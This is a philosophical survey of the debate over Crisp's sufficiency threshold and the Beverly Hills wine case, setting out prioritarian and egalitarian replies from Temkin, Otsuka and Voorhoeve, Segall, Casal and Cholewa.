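Wine may be a poor test of what people think about welfare. Crisp lets readers substitute another non-trivial good, but this is difficult because two units are a very large benefit on his scale. In his example of Rich's painful death, partial relief from several days of agony raises the level of Rich's whole life by one unit. If the numbers for the wine also measure whole lives, the wine benefits each recipient as much as two such acts of relief. Anyone who pictures a few pleasant dinners is imagining a much smaller benefit, and may feel indifferent just because so little seems to be at stake.

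The same case can be made with years of life instead of wine. Suppose some people will die at 80 and an equal number at 90, all in good health until the end, and we can give one group two more years. If each year adds one unit of well-being, the levels are those of the Beverly Hills case. Crisp thinks eighty years of high-quality life are enough for anyone, so on his view there is again no reason to favor either group. This seems harder to believe than the same verdict about wine. It is at least not absurd to think that the people who would die at 80 have a slightly stronger claim, and if they do, priority to the worse off does not stop at 80.

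Pain relief cases help the prioritarian less. If two people at welfare levels 80 and 90 have the same mild headache and we have one painkiller, it hardly seems to matter who gets it. But people may be thinking only about the headache and ignoring how well each life is going overall, in which case they might be just as indifferent between someone at 40 and someone at 90. Severe pain is also a poor test, because it puts both people at a low level while it lasts, and Crisp holds that compassion depends on present welfare as well as on whole lives.

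The judgement about years of life may also come from comparing people who die at 80 with people who die at 90, rather than from the priority view. Cholewa finds some reason to favour the Rich when the two groups share a world, but none when they live in separate worlds. Whether they share a world should make no difference to a prioritarian, since the levels and the benefits are the same. If the claim of the people who die at 80 also disappears when the groups have nothing to do with each other, the judgement supports egalitarians instead. Still, the change of good does some damage to Crisp's argument, because indifference isn't equally plausible for all goods that add the same amount of welfare, as it should be if only total welfare matters at this level.

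A survey of priority among the very well off could help here, but none seems to exist. The closest evidence concerns illness. In *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, Algander and Reisner (2016) describe data that Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used in 2009 to argue against the priority view. The data concern two impairments: a severe one that leaves a person bedridden except with other people's help, and a slight one that makes it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. One treatment would let a person with the severe impairment sit up unaided all day, and the other would cure the slight impairment.

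When people considered someone with an equal chance of developing either impairment, they tended to be indifferent between the treatments, which suggests that the two benefits are the same size. When half of a group would develop one impairment and half the other, people preferred to treat the worse-off half. This is evidence that people give priority to the bedridden. It does not bear directly on people at 80 and 90, but the same two questions would work well for Beverly Hills. The first would establish, without any numbers, that two luxuries are worth the same to a person, and the second would show whether people still favour the worse off.

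### Crisp's defence of the priority view

Otsuka and Voorhoeve drew a different lesson from these answers. They argued that a person's possible gains and losses can be balanced against each other because they belong to one life, whereas gains to one person don't compensate another for losses. A prioritarian who weights each possible outcome misses this difference, because they give a benefit at a low level of well-being the same extra weight whether or not anyone else has a competing claim.

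In *In Defence of the Priority View* (2011), Crisp responded on behalf of the view he had rejected eight years earlier. In one of his examples, orphans are at risk of a slight or a severe impairment. In their *Reply to Crisp* (2011), Otsuka and Voorhoeve point out that treating the slight impairment could be justified to each orphan as maximising that child's expected welfare. They still think the case against treating it is decisive, though weaker than when everyone already knows who will develop the severe impairment. They conclude that the example supports their position, since the justification for a treatment depends on more than the distribution it produces.

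Algander and Reisner are more sympathetic to prioritarians. They argue that what a person would choose for herself is a question of prudence, and that you need a further moral premise to conclude that others may always maximise her expected welfare. Prioritarians deny that premise, so an argument that assumes it begs the question. Otsuka and Voorhoeve reply to Crisp that their point about the separateness of persons doesn't depend on that premise. The remaining dispute is about whether benefits matter differently within one life and between lives.

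Crisp can defend the priority view against this objection without giving up his 2003 threshold, though the title of his response might suggest that he had. The compassion principle also gives weighted priority to the worse off below the threshold, so it needs a defence against the same objection, perhaps more urgently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Anandi has an equal chance of a severe or a slight impairment. One treatment would raise her from 2 to 4 if the impairment is severe, and the other would raise her from 7 to 10 if it is slight. A prioritarian who values welfare by its square root narrowly favours the first treatment, although the second has the higher expected welfare, but would switch if the second raised her to 10.5. If the threshold is 5 and we apply the compassion principle to each possible outcome, no improvement to the second treatment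 would be enough to make us choose it.

The Beverly Hills case also has a single-person version. Someone has an equal chance of ending up at 80 or at 90, and we can add two units to one of those outcomes. A prioritarian who weights outcomes would add them at 80. Crisp's 2003 view implies that neither choice is better, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve would presumably say that either is reasonable. Most people would probably be indifferent. But the survey respondents were also indifferent when one possible outcome was being bedridden, where Crisp thinks priority matters most, so indifference about a single life is not evidence that priority ends at 80.

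## The egalitarian replies

Egalitarians can easily explain why people are indifferent about a single life. That person isn't worse off than anyone else in the case, so there is no comparative unfairness. The two-group case is harder for them, because the Rich are worse off than the Super-rich through no fault of their own. Temkin argues that an egalitarian can either accept or reject Crisp's verdict, and he leaves the defense of prioritarianism to prioritarians.

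### Accepting the verdict

Egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can agree that the 10,000 Super-rich should get the wine, all things considered. It seems harder for them to agree that the Rich have no priority at all. Temkin thinks they could accept even this, for two reasons.

One egalitarian reply is that the example is easy to misread. The names "Super-rich" and "Rich" call to mind an actress who makes $20 million a picture and an actor who makes only $1 million. Both have far more money than they need, so a reader may assume that they are equally well off, and an egalitarian would then see no reason to favour either. Temkin admits that he first misread the case this way.

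Crisp concedes that the names mislead, but says he chose them to draw on a view many people already hold, that those in Beverly Hills have enough, "whether money or welfare". He wants the example to sharpen this view into a principle. This seems to make the problem worse, because the everyday view is probably mostly about money. It supports a principle about welfare only if people still hold it when they picture lives that actually go less well than others.

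The other reason is that, on two of the several measures of inequality Temkin thinks are plausible, it makes no difference whether a Rich or a Super-rich person gets the wine. One measure adds up how far everybody is from the median. In the actual world, both groups are well above the median, so two more units for a person in either group add two to the total. The other measure is the gap between the worst-off people and the average, which widens equally whichever person gets the two units.

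This explains indifference only when the two groups are the same size. With the original numbers, wine for the Rich adds 20 units to the total distance from the median and wine for the Super-rich adds 20,000, so the measure counts heavily against giving wine to the Super-rich. Other measures favour giving it to the Rich even when the groups are the same size. For example, if we add up the gaps between every pair of people, a gain to a Rich person adds less to the total than the same gain to a Super-rich person, because it narrows the gap between the Rich person and each of the Super-rich.

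Crisp replies that the case is not set in the actual world. He asks us to imagine being a god who can rain down cases of wine on either of two groups, who together make up the whole population. In that world, both of Temkin's measures favour the Rich:

| | Total distance from the median | Gap between worst off and average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 100 | 9.99 |
| Lafite for the Rich | 80 | 7.99 |
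| Latour for the Super-rich | 120 | 11.99 |

Crisp takes this as a reason to doubt both the measures and the egalitarian idea behind them, that undeserved inequality is bad in itself. At the least, it shows that these measures can't reconcile egalitarianism with his verdict. An egalitarian who reads the numbers correctly and imagines the case as its own world has to reject the verdict.

### Rejecting the verdict

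Temkin would rather neither group got more fine wine. He cites an estimate that well over ten million children die each year from readily preventable causes, and responds to the two options with "A pox on both alternatives!" If one group must get the wine, he would choose the ten Rich, as the better of two bad outcomes.

Part of this reaction is the thought that the money could help the children, which Crisp would agree with. But Temkin thinks something would be bad about the wine even if nobody could redirect the resources to people in need. In his view, it is terribly unfair that some people struggle to survive, and fail, while others live in luxury, and more luxury makes this worse. He is inclined to think it would be better overall if nobody got the wine, though his argument only requires that it would be better in one respect.

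Crisp answers that the world he was imagining contains no such children, and that including them "only confuses matters". This is a fair defence of the example, but his theory also applies to worlds that do contain them. If withholding the wine cannot help the children, the compassion principle gives no reason to withhold it, and anyone who shares Temkin's reaction will find this hard to accept. But withholding it would make some people worse off and nobody better off, so anyone moved by the levelling down objection will distrust that reaction.

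### Andrea and Becky

Temkin agrees that a proper test would leave out the badly off, and he offers one involving his two daughters. Andrea and Becky are both intelligent and healthy, with deep friendships and fantastic careers ahead of them. Andrea is slightly better off in every respect, and she is also luckier. She finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, while Becky, who isn't envious, takes similar walks and looks just as carefully but never finds anything.

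If Temkin were walking with Andrea and her sister Becky and saw a banknote on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, then let Becky find it. He would do this because Becky is worse off than her sister through sheer bad luck. He doesn't feel compassion for her, since her life lacks nothing important. Prioritarians would also favour Becky, but Temkin thinks they still owe Crisp an explanation, because saying that she is worse off only restates their principle.

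Crisp agrees that it would be kinder for Becky to find the money but denies that equality gives her any claim to it. Finding money would be a new experience for her, so she would enjoy it more than Andrea would enjoy another windfall. If so, the benefits are unequal and a utilitarian would favour Becky too. Temkin says that Andrea never loses the thrill, but a first find could still be more exciting. Stipulating that both would enjoy the money equally would fix this, and many people would probably still want Becky to find it. It would also help to make the sisters strangers, since parents have reasons to treat their children evenly that do not apply to a god distributing wine.

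Crisp then changes the case. Temkin sees a bill ahead but can't arrange for Becky to find it, and he can't pick it up because of his bad back. All he can do is kick it into a fast-flowing stream before Andrea gets there. Becky will never know either way. On Temkin's view there is some reason to kick it, since this would prevent a further inequality, but Crisp can't accept that.

Temkin can consistently say that kicking the bill would be better in one respect and worse overall. Still, Crisp seems right that most people would see nothing in favour of it. But the changed case doesn't explain away the original one. Someone might think that Becky should get the money if either sister can, and that there is no reason to keep it from Andrea if Becky can't. These judgements fit the priority view better than Temkin's view or Crisp's. They also fit what Crisp calls principle R, on which people's relative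 positions may matter when we decide who gets a good, even though inequality is not bad in itself. Crisp accepts that relative positions can matter in this way, but not among people who have enough.

Another of Temkin's tests separates egalitarians from prioritarians. He adds millions of other people, all equally deserving, to Andrea and Becky's world. The sisters remain as well off as before, and only everyone else's position changes.

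| How the sisters compare with everyone else | Crisp | Priority view | Egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are by far the best off | No priority for Becky over Andrea | Some priority for Becky | Some priority for Becky |
| Both are by far the worst off | No priority for Becky over Andrea | The same priority for Becky | A stronger case for each sister than when both are best off |
| Andrea is the best off and Becky the worst off | No priority for Becky over Andrea | The same priority for Becky | The strongest priority for Becky over Andrea |

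Temkin finds the egalitarian judgements compelling, though he acknowledges that not everyone will. They are hard to explain by the size of the thrill, since Becky would enjoy the money just as much in each world. In a companion paper, *Equality, priority or what?* (2003), Temkin argues that prioritarianism is no substitute for egalitarianism, and these scenarios show what it would leave out. A prioritarian can reply that prioritarianism should leave this out, because if Becky's life is equally good in all three worlds, it is not obvious why a benefit to her should matter more when strangers are doing better.

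### Compassion, desert and envy

To show that fairness is a separate concern from compassion, Temkin describes two versions of a case in which John is much worse off than Judy. In one, John made a free and fully informed choice against his better judgement, which he now deeply regrets. In the other, a tree branch fell on him during a walk. Temkin would want to help him either way if it took few resources, but feels a stronger pull to help the John who was hit by the branch. If the resources would otherwise go to a worthy charity, he might help only that John. Since John is equally miserable in both versions, Temkin attributes the difference to fairness.

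Crisp thinks desert can explain the difference between the two versions. John's responsibility for his position may weaken his claim to assistance, and this would also weaken the impartial spectator's compassion, which follows just claims. This could be true even if John doesn't deserve the harm. But later in the same reply Crisp says that many people who reflect seriously on desert find it problematic, because it depends on assumptions about free will that nobody has securely justified. Without desert, his explanation fails. He could then deny that the two versions differ, and he hints at this.

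The case of John and Judy can't settle the dispute about the wine. John is miserable, so a difference between the two versions would show only that fairness matters among the badly off. Temkin needs the case of Andrea and Becky to show that fairness still matters when everyone has enough.

Crisp more generally doubts comparative fairness because belief in it may have grown out of envy. In his original article, he models this hypothesis on John Stuart Mill's account of justice, which traces the sense of justice to natural impulses of self-defence and sympathy. On this hypothesis, people naturally envy those who do better and want them to lose what they have. Through sympathy they come to feel angry on behalf of others too, and over time the feeling turns into a principle. Crisp claims that a principle with this origin deserves suspicion, but not that egalitarians are themselves envious.

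Temkin finds the hypothesis "deeply implausible". People who feel guilty about their own good fortune do not envy themselves, and we can condemn the inequality between ancient clan leaders and their followers without wanting to be clan leaders. He also thinks sympathy spreads only attitudes we already find reasonable. If you hate your neighbour for no good reason, sympathy for you won't make me hate him too. So if I sympathise with your complaint of unfairness, I must already think you have been wronged.

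Crisp replies that he meant a more primitive, nonrational kind of sympathy, and now starts his story with resentment instead of envy. Suppose a hunter-gatherer finds no berries while a companion finds many. He feels angry, and his anger would subside if the companion dropped the berries in a pond. Later he feels the same anger when another child does better than his own, and eventually when one stranger does better than another.

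This story's one advantage is that it explains why egalitarians find something good in levelling down. Resentment would subside if the better off lost what they had, even if nobody else gained. The story is weaker as an argument against comparative fairness. Crisp offers it as a hypothesis, and grants that the principle may be worth accepting whatever its origin. A similar story could be told about compassion, which plausibly grew out of the same nonrational sympathy. If such an origin discredits fairness, Crisp needs to explain why it doesn't discredit compassion, the virtue on which he bases his own view.

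### Bad for nobody

Temkin traces much of the force of the levelling down objection to a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He and Crisp both reject this principle because of a problem Parfit raised about future people. If we use up the world's resources, different people will be born than if we had conserved them. None of them can say that we made them worse off, yet it seems wrong to leave them with much poorer lives than the others would have had.

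Crisp therefore proposes a narrower principle, the welfarist restriction, which applies only when the same people will exist whatever we choose. If a feature of an outcome makes someone undeservedly worse off, it can count in favour of that outcome only to the extent that it might make someone else better off. This still rules out any reason to lower everyone to 9.

Temkin objects to the word "undeservedly". He thinks most people would see something bad in vicious sinners faring better than saints, even if giving the sinners what they deserve would not make the saints any better off. That makes desert an impersonal ideal, meaning that its value lies at least partly beyond what it adds to anyone's welfare. If Crisp makes an exception for desert, Temkin sees no reason not to make one for comparative fairness too.

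In one of Temkin's examples, a child is afraid of dying. Parents often tell such a child that everyone dies. But suppose a few people have accidentally eaten berries that make them immortal, and the child asks why she has to die when Katie doesn't. He thinks she would be justified in complaining that this is unfair, even though the berries did her no harm. He does not conclude that it would be better overall if nobody had eaten them.

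Crisp answers that he included desert only so that people who believe in it could also accept the restriction. He suspects that once they see the restriction's appeal, they may give up desert. Temkin had listed friendship, knowledge, freedom and other goods as possible impersonal ideals. Crisp calls these "mixed" because they also contribute to people's welfare, and asks why any value they have beyond that should count if it makes no difference to anyone's life.

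The question is a good one, but it doesn't refute someone who already thinks the immortality berries unfair. The child can have grounds for complaint about something that makes no difference to how well her life goes. Temkin's example shows that the idea of unfairness without harm makes sense. It gives weaker support to the claim that such unfairness is a reason to deprive Katie of anything, and people who find the example compelling may only wish that the child could have a berry too.

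### Is inequality above the threshold harmless?

Other critics think sufficientarians are too quick to dismiss inequality among people who have enough. According to a passage in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Casal (2007) argues in *Why sufficiency is not enough* that the position "fails to establish" that unequal distributions of additional resources don't matter once everyone has enough. Someone can think it urgent to feed a starving person and still care how we divide what is left over. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes Casal as concluding that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

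The wine case avoids part of this criticism, since everyone in it has enough and Crisp is directly testing whether the worse off still have priority. But one case with a ten-unit gap is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Suppose twenty people are at 80 and one is at 81, and they all have enough. We can either raise each of the twenty by one unit, so that everyone is at 81, or raise the one person by twenty units to 101, the best possible life. Total welfare is 1,701 either way. If only total welfare matters above the threshold, these outcomes are equally good, which is much harder to believe than indifference about the wine.

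Nielsen (2017) acknowledges that every sufficiency view is open to this kind of complaint, because each implies a point above which inequality matters much less or not at all. Casal (2024) is firmer in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, where she considers the objections to combining the positive and negative theses within a single generation "decisive", though she thinks sufficiency remains important in debates about what we owe to future generations.

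Some critics also point to the harmful effects of high inequality, but Crisp can accept this point. If inequality makes people less healthy or weakens democracy, their welfare levels should already reflect the damage. Some sufficientarians also take relative positions into account. Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue that being much worse off than others can leave a person without enough freedom in absolute terms. But the Rich in Crisp's case presumably have plenty of freedom, so this argument gives them no priority.

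### What is the threshold for?

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks what value could make a threshold matter and finds none. His argument is about the goodness of outcomes, and he begins by looking for someone for whom a sufficientarian distribution is better.

The outcome sufficientarians prefer need not benefit the recipient more than the alternative would benefit someone else. A spoonful of caviar might give a homeless person exactly as much welfare as it would give a wealthy caviar lover, yet sufficientarians would still give it to the homeless person. The outcome's value doesn't come from the giver's compassion either, since it is just as good if a poor person escapes poverty by striking gold. It also doesn't come from the good of the group. If the threshold is a welfare level of 20, sufficientarians prefer two people at 21 and 22 to the same two at 19 and 25, although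 the total is lower.

Segall concludes that sufficiency, like equality, must rest on an impersonal value. In one of his examples, Bob's welfare is equally likely to be 19 or 21, and we have to choose a treatment before we know which. The first treatment would raise him to 21 if he is at 19, and the second would raise him to 30 if he is at 21. Each would otherwise do nothing. His expected welfare is 21 with the first and 24.5 with the second, so the second seems to be in his interest, but a view that gives absolute priority to benefits below 20 requires the first.

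This makes it awkward for a sufficientarian to criticise egalitarians for recommending what is in nobody's interest. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because the first treatment benefits Bob if he turns out to be at 19, whereas kicking the bill into the stream benefits nobody, however things turn out.

Segall then considers the impersonal values that might support a threshold, including autonomy, desert and fairness. A sufficientarian could say that the demands of fairness end once people have enough, but would still need to explain why they end there. Priority for the worse off does not explain it either, since it supports prioritarianism.

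The argument works best against views on which the importance of a benefit drops abruptly at the threshold. Segall sets aside views without absolute priority because egalitarians and prioritarians also think benefits below the threshold matter more than equal benefits above it. But egalitarians and prioritarians disagree with weak sufficientarians about people above the threshold. A weak sufficientarian can say that the badly off have a special claim that fades as their lives improve and ends when their lives are good enough. That doesn't seem more mysterious than a claim that fades but lasts until the best possible life. Crisp could add that he was asking what people have a just claim to, and Segall doesn't claim to refute sufficiency as a view about what we owe each other. However, the compassion principle also ranks outcomes, so Crisp can't avoid the challenge entirely.

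### One world or two

Cholewa tries to keep Crisp's threshold while also accounting for comparative fairness by distinguishing three versions of the wine case. If the Rich and the Super-rich live in our world, among billions of poorer people, Cholewa leaves open who should get the wine. If they are the only members of one society, as Crisp intended, the Rich are about 0.1 per cent of the population and are undeservedly worse off than everyone else. Cholewa thinks this gives the Rich some priority, although the much larger number of Super-rich may outweigh it. If the two groups live in separate, unconnected worlds, Cholewa would give the wine to the Super-rich.

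To explain these verdicts, Cholewa adds a second threshold, which depends on how well off others in the same society are. Suppose Crisp's fixed threshold is 25, and a society's worst-off group is at 30 while its best-off group is at 50. Everyone has enough in Crisp's sense. But the relative threshold might be 40, and people below it would then have some priority, though not absolute priority. Once every group had passed 40, the relative threshold would move to 45, and so on. This threshold does not apply between separate worlds, because comparative fairness requires groups that we can reasonably compare.

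The judgement about a single society is plausible, but the separate-worlds version needs equal numbers of people in each group to test Crisp's strong claim. The relative threshold is also vulnerable to the levelling down objection. If the best-off group fell from 50 to 31, the threshold would presumably fall as well, and the people at 30 might then count as having enough even though their own lives had not improved.

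It is also unclear which groups we can reasonably compare. Cholewa suggests that, for political purposes, the relative threshold may need to be set at the level of nation-states or bodies like the European Union. But if fairness applied only within national borders, it could not explain what troubles Temkin about fine wine in Beverly Hills while children die in other countries.
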